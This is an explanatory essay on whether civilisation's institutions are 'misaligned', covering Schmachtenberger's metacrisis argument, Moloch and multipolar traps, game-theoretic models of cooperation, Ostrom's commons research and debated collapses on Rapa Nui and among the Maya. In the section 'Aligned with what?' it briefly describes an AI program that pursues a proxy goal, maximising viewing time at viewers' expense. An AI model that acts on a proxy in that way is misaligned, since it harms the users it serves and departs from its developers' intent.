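# Whether civilisation's institutions work against humanity's long-term interests, and what that would mean for governing AI

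## The claim that civilisation itself is misaligned

Structural misalignment is the claim that institutions regularly lead to outcomes that damage people's long-term interests, whoever runs them. An institution here is a lasting set of rules and organisations that shapes what people do, such as a market, a state, a company or a treaty. Some writers on global risk extend the claim to civilisation as a whole. They argue that civilisation ordinarily produces arms races, ruined farmland and unsafe technology, and that blaming particular leaders or firms does not explain these harms.

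The best known of these writers is Daniel Schmachtenberger, whose video interviews on the subject have drawn hundreds of thousands of views. He and others use the word "metacrisis" for the idea that the main global risks share common causes. Jonah Wilberg's *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* (2025) brought the idea to people who work on AI governance, the study of which laws, company practices and international agreements could make AI safe. Wilberg had found only a few references to the idea on LessWrong, a forum where many of these people write.

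### The argument and its three strengths

Schmachtenberger's talks and Wilberg's summary of them support an argument in five steps:

1. The main global risks, among them nuclear war, ecological breakdown and dangerous AI, share causes.
2. Those causes are perverse incentives (rewards for doing harm), race dynamics (pressure on rivals to give up safety or other values because whoever does not will fall behind) and selection (practices and organisations that compete better become more common, whether or not they are good for people).
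3. These causes mark civilisation in general, and not only certain periods, countries or industries.
4. A civilisation with these features tends to preserve them, for example by rewarding people for beliefs that justify it.
5. So repairing one risk at a time will fail, because the same causes will produce another.

Schmachtenberger calls the shared causes "generator functions" and gives examples in *Transcript of Episode 7* of The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast. If wild land earns its owner nothing but would make money as a farm, it will become a farm. If companies make more from war than from peace, some of them will push for war. He argues that someone will eventually act on a strong incentive to do harm, just as a niche in an ecosystem eventually gets filled.

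Rivalry is much older than civilisation, but he argues that technology now makes it fatal. When a lion runs slightly faster, it catches the slower gazelles and the faster ones breed, so neither species gets far ahead. But people improve their tools by thinking, so a fishing fleet can lengthen its nets far more quickly than fish can evolve to escape them. A global civilisation with weapons of mass destruction can also damage the whole biosphere, whereas earlier civilisations damaged their own regions.

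Wilberg supports step 4 by arguing that a civilisation typically gives people incentives to endorse ideas that validate the way it works, which dampens efforts to change it even if nobody plans this. Schmachtenberger argues that incentives also end up shaping the laws written to restrain them, because companies that would lose money under a new law pay for lobbyists, back the candidate who opposes it, or move their headquarters abroad. Rutt, arguing a case he did not necessarily hold, replied that governments could keep money out of politics and put a price on externalities, the costs that fall on people who had no part in a decision. He suggested a carbon tax that would start at $50 a ton and reach $200 after 15 years, with a matching tariff on imports from countries that refused to join. Schmachtenberger answered that other countries would go on buying the untaxed goods, and that voters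 in the taxing country would demand repeal as they fell behind. He holds that this kind of repair is impossible in principle, but he describes only pressure against it, and we would need to study actual cases to learn how often that pressure succeeds.

Step 5 does not follow from shared causes alone. Poverty contributes to both malaria and tuberculosis, yet malaria drugs still work. Schmachtenberger also needs to show that new dangers arrive about as fast as people deal with old ones, and that with dangers this large a single failure may be final. In his outline of catastrophic risk, Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors*, he allows that people might slow the risks one at a time "with radical investment", but maintains that the risks are inevitable as long as their causes remain.

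People who call institutions misaligned can mean at least three things, and it is easy to slide from one to the next.

The weakest version is that some institutions are misaligned. Hardly anyone disputes this, and Wilberg reports that AI governance textbooks accept it.

A stronger version is that most institutions are misaligned by default, so they drift towards rewarding harm unless people keep correcting them. Someone can believe this and still think the corrections often succeed. Richard Ngo holds a similar view, which Wilberg discusses in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*. Ngo sees failure to coordinate as the normal condition, as lack of technology once was, and thinks people overcome it through particular achievements in law, governance and moral thinking.

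Schmachtenberger holds the strongest version of the claim, that civilisation as such is misaligned. In Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk* he writes that any civilisation which leaves the generator functions in place "will inexorably self-terminate", and in an interview with Future Thinkers he says that merely to survive, people must be different from how they have ever been in the history of civilisation. He therefore calls for a "third attractor", a stable future that is neither collapse nor authoritarian control. The short statement of his argument traces *all* human-made catastrophic risks to the generator functions, but the longer outline says "almost all".

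The versions of the claim differ in the evidence they need as well as in what they imply for policy. One bad market is enough to prove the weakest version, but even a long list of bad markets would not prove the strongest. A few harms that people ended for good through ordinary lawmaking would count against the strongest version.

### From the Club of Rome to AI governance

Much of this argument is more than fifty years old. It appears in *The Predicament of Mankind* (1970), a research proposal from the Club of Rome, an informal international group of scientists, educators and business leaders. The proposal lists 49 "continuous critical problems", including malnutrition, urban sprawl, pesticides and the spread of weapons. It argues that treating these as separate is a mistake, and calls the "meta-system of problems" they form the "problematique". Its three hypotheses are that the predicament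 is a single system covering the planet, that the real trouble comes from the way problems interact, and that any acceptable way out will probably require fundamental changes in social and institutional structures. If partial cures were as inadequate as the Club suspected, every such cure would make the whole worse, which is step 5 or something close to it.

The Club of Rome thought that institutions had fallen behind because people had built them for a slower and simpler world. This is a less alarming diagnosis than the claim that institutions' incentives corrupt each attempt to reform them. The Club estimated that one to five years remained for effective action on nuclear escalation, and five to seven for action on widening famine. From two proposed research programmes it chose a computer simulation of the world, which led to *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Jones (2022) finds that many people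 now regard that report as prescient, but that many of the original criticisms remain justified because several significant predictions did not come true.

The blogger Scott Alexander made competition central to the argument in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which popularised the term "multipolar trap" for competition that makes every party sacrifice something it values and leaves none of them ahead. He personified such traps as Moloch, the Canaanite god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, but did not suppose that anything was actually in charge. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *Moloch's bargain*, he explains that thinking of the system as an agent shows how unlike an agent it is.

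In his slides for a September 2025 talk, *Metacrisis and AI governance*, Wilberg re-examines Alexander's 14 examples and concludes that they have no common dynamic, although some combine perverse incentives, races and selection. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, leaves the cooperative player worse off but eliminates neither player. For the core examples, he proposes a model from evolutionary game theory. His conclusion somewhat weakens step 1. If incentives, races and selection are separate mechanisms that combine in different ways, two risks may "share causes" only in the sense that they belong to the same category, as two illnesses do.

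Wilberg traces the history of the word "metacrisis" in *Metacrisis* (2025). The earliest broad use he finds is from 2011, when David Lane and Sander van der Leeuw blamed financial, energy and climate crises on the way society organises innovation. A group of philosophers took up the word in a 2015 anthology and put more weight on "inner" causes such as worldviews and the search for meaning. Schmachtenberger turned attention back to "outer" causes. He grants that culture matters but doubts that changing it would be enough, because an AI company that adopted a wiser and more cautious culture would lose its market to a faster competitor.

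### The evidence and two rival views

For the thesis that human civilisation has so far been misaligned with core human values, Wilberg reports four kinds of evidence from Schmachtenberger:

- ecological damage in most historical cultures, with overfarming and deforestation leading to collapse on Easter Island, among the Maya and in Mesopotamia;
- the adoption of farming in the Neolithic, which on this account made people less healthy and worse off;
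- present dangers from nuclear weapons and AI;
- wars over resources, which recur throughout history although the parties together lose more than they gain.

His slides add inequality, and the dependence of economies on interest and exponential growth.

These items support different parts of the argument. The collapses, if they happened as described, show societies destroying themselves. Farming societies spread across most of the world, so farming would instead show that selection can favour a practice that makes people's lives worse. Wilberg lists the nuclear and AI dangers as results of "core civilizational dynamics", which is what the argument needs to establish. Until someone traces their causes independently, including them restates the thesis without supporting it.

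The main rival view is that modern institutions have, on balance, brought progress. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) says that, despite ups and downs, long-term progress in science, technology and values has tended to make lives "longer, freer, and more prosperous". Wilberg finds the same assumption in much AI governance writing. Someone who holds this view can accept that many institutions are misaligned, provided that the gains outweigh the harms and that people get better at fixing what goes wrong. Schmachtenberger's side replies, in the Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024), that the usual idea of progress omits or downplays its side effects.

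Other critics would dispute the causes of civilisation's harms rather than the tally of harms and benefits. An actor-centred explanation attributes a harm to the choices or character of particular people, firms or governments, where others in the same position would have acted differently. A structural explanation attributes it to incentives and pressures that would have pushed almost anybody in that position the same way. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, distinguish the two by asking what would happen if one person behaved differently. Analysts who worry about misuse of AI want to stop a malicious user, and those who worry about accidents want a more careful engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that in many situations neither change would reduce the risk much. To understand an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep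 than what set it off.

An Uber self-driving car killed someone in a crash in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Both the engineers' recklessness and the pressure on them can explain part of what happened. For that reason, the forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats "structural" as a perspective that can also help explain accidents and misuse, rather than as a separate class of risks.

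One can accept structural explanations without accepting structural misalignment. Zwetsloot and Dafoe limit their claim to "many situations", and they are encouraged by treaties that held off dangerous technologies at least for a while. The pressure that explains a harm in one industry may be absent in another, or a competent regulator may be able to counter it.

### Aligned with what?

The term "alignment" comes from AI research, where an aligned system does what its developers or users intend and a misaligned one competently pursues something else. If a company wants satisfied viewers but trains a program to maximise viewing time, the program may learn to recommend videos that people cannot stop watching and later regret. Markets can go wrong in a similar way, because profit is an imperfect proxy for usefulness to customers.

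The analogy is incomplete because a program can be judged against its developers' intentions, but nobody designed civilisation, and its members want different things. Wilberg recognises this problem in a slide headed "Alignment to what?" He wants alignment to people's "real values" and to the biosphere. He rejects alignment to a single person or to current norms and institutions, because neither ensures good outcomes. He calls alignment to real values "full-stack alignment", a phrase borrowed from *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which uses it for aligning AI and institutions together.

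The phrase "real values" doesn't specify whose values count. The owners of a fishing fleet, their crews, the people who will want to fish there in fifty years and the fish themselves have different stakes in this year's catch. A society could serve its people well and still harm the biosphere. The period matters just as much. If farming shortened the lives of the first farmers but eventually made modern medicine possible, it harmed people at first and helped them over a longer period, so whether it was "misaligned" depends on the period considered. If the standard is people's long-term interests, an arrangement isn't good merely because it benefits one generation. That standard doesn't settle how to weigh one group's loss against another's gain, so anyone judging a particular case has to specify who was harmed and when.

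### Three questions for the cases

The history of a particular harm can count for or against the claim, depending on the answers to three questions.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is whether other actors in the same position would have done the same. The actor-centred explanation is stronger if rival firms or neighbouring states faced the same pressures and chose differently. The structural explanation is stronger if they all did much the same thing, or if those who held back lost their place to others who did not.

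*Did changing the rules change the result?* If it did, that suggests the rules and incentives were driving the harm, as step 2 requires. It also means that people repaired one problem on its own. This counts against step 5, the claim that such repairs will not work for long, if the repair lasted and the harm did not come back in another form.

A cause supports step 3 only if it is general, meaning that it can arise almost anywhere, as competition for land or military advantage can. A run of dry decades in one river valley and the stubbornness of one chemical company are local causes. Without step 3, the argument is about certain institutions, however many, and not about civilisation.

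## How competition can produce outcomes nobody wants

Schmachtenberger blames the main global risks on perverse incentives, races and selection. The simplest model of a perverse incentive is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game. A version for whole populations adds selection.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two villages fish the same lake. Each season, without knowing what the other will do, a village either limits its catch ("cooperates") or takes all it can ("defects"). A village's payoff depends on both choices:

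| | The other village cooperates | The other village defects |
|---|---|---|
| This village cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| This village defects | 5 | 1 |

A village that defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other village cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Each village therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 each when they could have had 3. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party does better by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. Two AI companies deciding whether to delay a product for safety tests could be in the same position.

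Real people often cooperate in a single round anyway, because they care about fairness or about the other player. That helps less if generous players lose ground to selfish ones over time, as they do in the model Wilberg uses in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*. A large population contains only cooperators and defectors, who meet in random pairs and play one round. The better a type does, the faster it multiplies. This can happen through having offspring, profitable firms expanding or people copying successful neighbours, so nobody in the model has to calculate anything.

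Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and earns 3, and otherwise earns nothing, so its average payoff is f_C = 3x. A defector earns 5 from cooperators and 1 from other defectors, so f_D = 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x. Under the replicator equation, the standard equation for selection in such models, a type grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less. With two types this comes to:

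dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

The left-hand side is the speed at which the share of cooperators changes. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when either type is rare, and the last bracket determines the direction. With these payoffs,

f_C − f_D = 3x − (1 + 4x) = −(1 + x),

which is negative for every possible x. Cooperation dies out from any start below 100%, and a population made up entirely of cooperators lasts only until the first defector arrives. If cooperators start at 99%, they are down to half after 2.5 units of time and to 1% after about 6.6. (In one unit, a payoff advantage of 1 multiplies the ratio between the types by about 2.7.)

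Meanwhile, the average payoff falls from almost 3 to 1. The payoff to defectors falls too, from nearly 5 each for the first few to 1 each at the end. Selection doesn't prevent this, because at every point a defector earns more than a cooperator.

### What reverses the decline

Now suppose that each defector has to pay a fine F in every round. The difference between the payoffs becomes

f_C − f_D = F − 1 − x.

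If F is above 2, this is positive for every value of x, and cooperation spreads from any starting level above zero until everyone cooperates. If F is below 1, cooperation still dies out.

When the fine is between 1 and 2, the population ends up mixed. With a fine of 1.5, defecting against a cooperator still earns more than cooperating (3.5 against 3), but defecting against another defector earns less (−0.5 against 0). Defectors therefore do better than cooperators only while they are a minority, and the population settles with half its members cooperating. Everyone then earns 1.5, only half a point more than with no fine, unless someone returns the fines to them. A weak penalty can therefore change behaviour substantially but recover little of what people lost.

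People who expect to meet again can punish each other without any fine. A player using the strategy "tit-for-tat" cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Let w be the chance that another round follows. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 3 per round, or 3/(1 − w) on average over the whole encounter. A constant defector who meets a tit-for-tat player earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w) on average. Tit-for-tat earns more when w is above one half, which means the average encounter lasts more than two rounds. Constant defection then cannot displace tit-for-tat once tit-for-tat is common.

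Tit-for-tat still has to become common. If w is 0.9, a tit-for-tat player earns 30 over all its rounds with another tit-for-tat player and 9 with a defector. A defector earns 14 with a tit-for-tat player and 10 with another defector. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads if it starts with more than about 6% of the population and dies out if it starts with less. Universal cooperation and universal defection are then both attractors, states towards which a changing system tends to move from many starting points. Cooperation also requires that players recognise each other, remember what happened and don't know which round will be the last. If they know, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

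In a February 2026 sequel, Wilberg considered repeated play and players who can choose their partners. Suppose some fraction of each player's meetings are with its own type and the rest are random. With the payoffs used here, cooperation takes over from any starting point once that fraction is above one half. Reputations, audits and the freedom to leave a bad partner help cooperators find each other. They help much less when a harm spreads to everyone, because a country can't move away from another country's carbon dioxide. A reader raised this objection, and Wilberg accepted that such effects are weaker in games with many players, though he thinks some remain.

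Wilberg had been more pessimistic in December 2025, when he argued that the evolutionary model covers a whole population and all its dealings. A disarmament treaty or better management at one company would therefore leave most of the payoffs unchanged, and nobody can realistically change them all at once. But this follows only if society is one big game. If it is many separate games, people can permanently fix the lake even if the arms race continues. Wilberg went on to concede that payoffs differ between parts of society. He recommended rules that make the people and organisations who follow them more successful, so that others will copy them.

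### Who pays for the fine

The example so far has not explained who enforces the fine. Someone has to watch the lake, catch offenders and make them pay, which takes time or money. Everyone who cooperates benefits from the enforcement whether or not they contributed to it, so enforcement is a second collective action problem.

Suppose 90% of a population cooperates, each defector is fined 2.5, and some cooperators contribute 0.1 each to enforcement. Defectors earn 2.1, cooperators who contribute earn 2.6, and cooperators who don't contribute earn 2.7, so both defectors and contributors become less common. As contributors decline, so does the funding for enforcement. Once the expected fine falls below 1.9, defecting again earns more than cooperating. Fining cooperators who don't contribute would fix this, but enforcing those fines would also need funding.

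*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (2010) compares two ways to organise punishment. Individuals can punish offenders themselves, or a group can set up a common fund for punishment in advance. Individuals spend nothing when nobody offends, which also makes it hard to tell who would have helped punish. With a fund, members have to pay even when nobody offends, but the group can easily see who hasn't paid.

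*On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2004) reports that leaving punishment to individuals in experiments raises contributions to a common project but usually brings little or no net gain. Punishing is expensive, and people sometimes punish those who contributed most. According to *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society* (Mathew, 2017), groups solve the problem more reliably when members pay a single authority to punish.

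Mathew's own study is of the Turkana, about a million herders in northern Kenya who manage without such an authority. They sometimes gather a few hundred men to raid a neighbouring group's cattle, and each man runs about a 1% risk of dying. A coward's age group, the men of about his age, may beat or fine him. Mathew told Turkana adults stories about a warrior who sees another man's cowardice, and varied the warrior's response. They disapproved far more of a warrior who did nothing than of one who punished the coward appropriately, and even more of one who punished too harshly or punished an innocent man. They also expected the age group to agree on a punishment first.

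Norms about punishing can therefore take the place of a paid enforcer, at least in how people judge stories, but Mathew found no reported case of anyone directly punishing a man for failing to punish. The example also shows that cooperation within a group can harm outsiders, since the neighbours lose their cattle when the Turkana solve a hard collective action problem.

### Alexander's multipolar traps

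Scott Alexander's essay on Moloch turns this mechanism into a theory of history. In his example, rats reach an empty island full of food and have time to make art. They multiply until food runs short. Some then give up art to spend more time foraging, and slightly fewer of their young die. After enough generations there are no artists left, and any rats that take up art again soon die out. Alexander sees multipolar traps of this kind in markets and arms races too.

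Life is not that bad, and Alexander gives four reasons why. Resources are sometimes plentiful, as when a dead whale sinks to the sea floor and feeds everything around it for a while. Physical limits can make cruelty inefficient, since starving workers get little done. Competition often rewards giving people what they want. A coffee plantation, for example, has to attract both drinkers and pickers. People also coordinate through governments, customs, guilds and friendships. Alexander expects technology to undermine the first three. A machine that picks coffee more cheaply, for instance, removes the owner's reason to offer pickers decent wages. That leaves coordination, but the organisations that provide it are full of people competing for votes, jobs and status.

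The rats fit the evolutionary model well, and Wilberg identifies two more of Alexander's examples that do: firms that pay fair wages losing their market to firms that don't, and cancer cells outgrowing healthy ones. In each case one type replaces another, which does not happen in most of the other examples.

The remedies differ as well. Alexander imagines a country where everyone gives themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, because everyone else must kill anyone who stops. If the citizens could agree to stop together, nobody would have a reason to start again, so one agreement would solve the problem permanently. But a firm that agrees to pay fair wages can still gain by breaking its word, so that agreement needs continuing enforcement.

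The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, objects that if the theory were right, the world would be far worse than it is. He argues that people who despair in this way tacitly assume near-perfect competition, in which many sellers offer identical goods, newcomers can enter freely and everyone knows everything relevant. Real markets seldom come close to this. He finds that most of Alexander's 14 examples usually turn out tolerably: coffee does not keep getting poisoned, local governments pass plenty of rules that businesses dislike, and most people die of something other than cancer. He makes an exception for the US Congress, and concedes that this record would offer no protection against an extremely powerful AI.

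Wilberg replies that critics cannot refute Alexander by pointing to everyday cooperation unless they also show that it doesn't depend on a temporary glut. He directs this at *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* among others, and suggests that the best examples of cooperation may come from the modern period, when people have been burning fuel that took millions of years to form. This is a fair challenge, but if every success is attributed to a temporary glut, and nobody says how long a glut can last, then no amount of cooperation could prove Alexander wrong. Cooperation that lasted for generations among people facing scarcity would be a better test.

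### Does failure to cooperate need a cause?

In *Meditations on Mot*, Richard Ngo argues that failure to coordinate is normal and doesn't need Moloch to explain it. He compares Moloch to an invented theory that blames another Canaanite god, Mot, for the lack of technology, including deaths from diseases nobody can cure and the absence of flying cars. The theory is silly because no single force holds technology back; people just haven't invented everything yet. Ngo would keep Moloch as a rallying cry, but not as an explanation for why the world is as it is.

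Ngo also thinks Alexander's idea of coordination, with one gardener deciding where everything goes, is too simple. He thinks coordination takes invention, as science does, and he ranks the limited liability company with the steam engine. In his view, coordination also takes long practical work to build trust and settle details, and it needs protection from people who would hijack it, as fascist and communist rulers did when they came to power by praising unity.

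Wilberg answers that the evolutionary model supplies the single force that Ngo says is missing. The replicator equation determines how the share of cooperators changes over time, much as the law of gravity determines how a falling body moves. On this view, a force causes cooperation to decline as literally as gravity causes a body to fall.

Wilberg is right that cooperation can decay in a way that technology usually doesn't. Owning wheels doesn't give a village's neighbours a reason to destroy theirs. But when a village limits its catch, overfishing becomes more profitable for its neighbour, because a defector earns 5 from a cooperator and only 1 from another defector. With payoffs like these, incentives push cooperation back down after people have built it up.

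The comparison with gravity is too strong, though. Gravity pulls in the same direction everywhere, but the sign of f_C − f_D depends on the payoffs, and a fine above 2 reverses it. The replicator equation shows what follows from a set of payoffs, but not how common those payoffs are. To treat the decline as a universal law, Wilberg would have to show that most social life resembles a one-off prisoner's dilemma between strangers, with no penalties. His own sequels describe several ways in which it doesn't. Ngo and Wilberg could both accept the mathematics and still disagree about how long cooperation lasts in practice.

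### Ostrom's forests, fisheries and canals

The best field evidence on that question concerns common-pool resources, such as forests, fisheries and irrigation water, which many people use and any of them can overuse. Until the 1980s, many scholars presumed that users could not organise themselves, and recommended government control or private ownership instead. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many groups that had done so. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), reports that letting people talk to each other reduces overharvesting in experiments, contrary to game theory's prediction. Large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world also gave her reason to doubt that governments always manage such resources better than users do.

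In 1990 Ostrom proposed eight "design principles" that seemed to characterise the arrangements that last. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked them against 91 later studies. The studies averaged 3.73 on a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The nine purely theoretical ones averaged 2.33, which means that much of the criticism came from studies without field data. The reviewers also coded 77 individual cases, splitting three of the principles in two. The table shows how many successful and failed cases had each feature, though few cases had information on all of them.

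| Feature | Successes with / without it | Failures with / without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 / 2 | 8 / 22 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 / 4 | 9 / 7 |
| Limits on use that suit local conditions | 20 / 0 | 5 / 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to what users put in | 11 / 1 | 1 / 9 |
| Most users can take part in changing the rules | 20 / 6 | 7 / 16 |
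| Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 / 3 | 10 / 18 |
| Monitors are users, or answer to them | 27 / 2 | 1 / 8 |
| Penalties that fit the offence | 13 / 4 | 7 / 12 |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 / 2 | 8 / 6 |
| Governments let users make their own rules | 28 / 3 | 13 / 7 |
| Local bodies nested within larger ones | 27 / 4 | 13 / 7 |

Several of these features correspond to terms in the model. Penalties act as the fine F. Clear membership means the same people meet repeatedly, and monitoring lets them know who defected. Success was most strongly associated with accountable monitors, who bear on the problem of who enforces the rules. Of the 28 cases with accountable monitors, 27 succeeded, compared with 2 of the 10 without.

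Villagers in Jylachitti, Nepal, hired two guards for their forest, paid them with contributions from every household and checked their work. In Dhulkhel, also in Nepal, local authorities paid the forest guards and villagers did not supervise them. By the end of the study, people there were starting to take too much wood. Other communities hardly need guards. Farmers in a Peruvian irrigation system water one section of land at a time, so everyone can see who is taking water, and enforcement costs almost nothing.

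These figures are correlations, and some of the causation may run the other way. Agrawal and Chhatre, whose work Cox and colleagues cite, studied 95 community forests in India and found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards once a forest is in trouble. The reviewers also worked at Indiana University, where Ostrom's research group had developed the principles. To guard against bias, they had two people score each study and used the lower score when the two disagreed.

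Even so, the cases are hard to reconcile with the theory that cooperation lasts only while resources are plentiful. Some communities in the Andes still share irrigation water by a method that goes back to the Incas, and farmers in northern New Mexico rely on water agreements more than a century old. Both have special rules for dry years that change the usual shares so that every household gets enough to survive. These farmers have kept cooperating through shortages, whereas Alexander's rats stop cooperating when resources become scarce.

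The review also describes failures. At Chilika Lake in India, outsiders began competing with traditional fishing communities in the 1990s, and the conflict ended in violence in 1999, when four people were shot. Some communities that had long looked after their forests struggled once timber markets reached them. So an arrangement that works locally can still fail under pressure from outside, as Schmachtenberger would expect.

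Ostrom's cases fit the strongest version of the structural claim less well than the middle one, that institutions tend to drift towards harm unless people keep correcting them. Users made rules, paid for enforcement and kept a shared resource going, often for generations and without first changing civilisation as a whole. But many of these groups relied on keeping others out. Pinkerton and Weinstein, also cited in the review, report that villagers controlled fishing mainly by excluding outsiders. Nobody can exclude others from the atmosphere, so countries that want to protect it must persuade the rest to join them or penalise them for staying out.

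## Past collapses on Rapa Nui, in the Maya lowlands and in Mesopotamia

Schmachtenberger's historical evidence begins with societies that ruined the land they lived on and then collapsed. Rapa Nui (Easter Island), the Maya lowlands and Mesopotamia are standard examples, partly because of the geographer Jared Diamond's bestseller *Collapse* (2005). Diamond considers five factors in a collapse: the environmental damage people do, changes in climate, hostile neighbours, the loss of trading partners, and the way a society responds to its problems.

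A past collapse supports the claim that civilisation is misaligned only if people caused the environmental damage, the damage caused the decline, and most societies face the pressures behind it. Abandoned monuments and a missing forest are not enough to establish all three.

### Rapa Nui

Polynesian settlers reached Rapa Nui by about 1250 and found it covered in palms. In Diamond's account, the population grew to perhaps 15,000 while rival chiefs competed to put up ever larger stone statues. The islanders cut trees to move the statues, build canoes and clear fields. Once the trees were gone, they could not build canoes for deep-sea fishing, and their soil washed away. Famine, war and cannibalism followed, and the population crashed in the 1600s. European visitors in the 1700s estimated that 1,500 to 3,000 people lived there, which would be 10% to 20% of Diamond's peak figure.

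The collapse on Rapa Nui now looks doubtful. If it did happen, and competitive building by chiefs caused it, it is a good example of race dynamics, because a chief who stopped building would have lost standing to the others.

In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of the supposed population crash in the DNA of 15 islanders whose remains collectors took to Paris in the 1870s and 1930s. These people lived after the time of the crash but were probably born before the disasters of the 1860s. When only a few people survive a catastrophe, their descendants share few ancestors, and particular genetic variants occur together more often than chance would predict. Each generation reshuffles the variants a little, so geneticists can estimate roughly when a population was small.

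The ancestral population of the 15 islanders was smallest about 28 generations before their birth, around the time of settlement, and then grew steadily. The team also simulated histories with a second crash of varying severity. Crashes that left half the population or less did not fit the genomes, and the best fit had no second crash. A milder loss is harder to exclude, and the method tracks relative changes in population size rather than the number of people on the island. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues point out that it also cannot measure ecological damage.

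Rapa Nui's population did collapse later. In the 1860s Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders, and after a smallpox outbreak only about 110 people remained.

People who think the island had a large early population have argued that making the statues would have taken hordes of people, according to the University of Arizona's *Study challenges popular idea that Easter Islanders committed 'ecocide'*. In *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024) asked how many people the island's rock gardens could feed. Islanders grew sweet potatoes in these gardens, where stones kept the soil moist and added nutrients. The team trained a program on gardens they had surveyed on foot, then used it to search short-wave infrared satellite images, which help to distinguish damp soil and different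 minerals. They found 0.76 square kilometres of gardens. An earlier satellite survey had estimated 4.9 to 21.1 square kilometres, but it had misclassified some roads and lava flows as gardens.

From this area they calculated that the gardens could support at most 3,901 people. But the calculation mistakenly uses 760 hectares. The gardens' 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares, which gives a maximum of about 390 people by the same method. The smaller area seems to be intended, since Binghamton University, where two of the researchers work, describes the gardens as covering about 180 acres, or 73 hectares. Gardens that size could not have fed even the 3,000 people Europeans reported. Either the islanders got most of their food elsewhere or the survey missed many gardens.

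In Science News' *New study challenges the idea that Rapa Nui islanders caused an ‘ecocide’*, the archaeologist Christopher Stevenson objects that the survey's program was trained only on gardens near the coast and missed known gardens on the slopes of the largest volcano. Sarah Sherwood and Jo Anne Van Tilburg add that people also farmed fertile soil that needed no stones. The survey is good evidence that earlier maps overstated the extent of the gardens, but it can't establish the island's maximum population.

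Radiocarbon dates are a third source of evidence, since more people leave more charcoal and rubbish to date. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, a 2020 study, finds several declines before European contact, each lasting generations, and links them to climate and the loss of palms. A 2021 study, *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, attributes these apparent declines to sampling error and to the way scientists convert radiocarbon measurements into calendar years. It finds no support for a collapse, though it has too few dates to show whether deforestation or climate affected the population. The genomes are better evidence than either study's dates because they do not depend on how much rubbish survived.

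Researchers agree that the forest disappeared. The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, who also worked on the garden survey, attribute much of the loss to rats that arrived in the settlers' canoes. In *Rethinking the Fall of Easter Island* (2006), Hunt pointed to ancient palm nuts with gnaw marks, and to a plain in Hawaii where forest declined after rats came but before people settled there. In 2025 Hunt and Lipo published a model in which a single breeding pair multiplies to more than ten million rats within about fifty years, enough to eat nearly all the palm nuts. Old palms would then die without being replaced, and the forest could disappear without anyone deciding to cut down the last tree, the decision that puzzled Diamond.

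But rats eat seeds and seedlings and do not fell grown palms. Davis and colleagues describe how islanders burned palms to enrich poor soil, and the 2020 radiocarbon study finds that demand for farmland best explains the decline in palm pollen. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues treat people and rats as joint causes, which seems the safest reading.

The islanders and their rats destroyed the forest, and with it the timber for voyaging canoes, but this probably did not destroy their society. Diamond's own book also gives reasons not to generalise from the island. He considers Rapa Nui one of the most fragile environments in the Pacific, because it is dry, cool, remote and short of the volcanic ash that renews soil elsewhere. He contrasts it with Tikopia, a much smaller island where people with similar origins and technology have lived for about 3,000 years. The Tikopians limited their numbers, turned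 the forest into orchards and, around 1600, killed all their pigs because the pigs ate too much of the food people needed.

### The Maya lowlands

Between about AD 750 and 950, kingdoms across the Maya lowlands, in what is now Guatemala, Belize and southern Mexico, stopped putting up monuments to their kings, and people left many of the great cities. Diamond argues that too many people were farming too little land, that they stripped the hillsides of trees, and that drought then struck. He also blames the kings for concentrating on wars, monuments and extracting food from the peasants instead of dealing with these problems.

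The best rainfall records come from stalagmites. Water dripping into a cave leaves a thin layer of mineral each year, and the ratio of heavy to light oxygen in the layer reflects how much rain fell. James, Carolin and colleagues (2025), in *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico*, used a stalagmite with layers thick enough to separate wet seasons from dry ones. Maize depends on the summer rains, and a yearly average can hide a failed summer. They found eight runs of at least three years between 871 and 1021 in which the wet season failed, the longest lasting 13 years.

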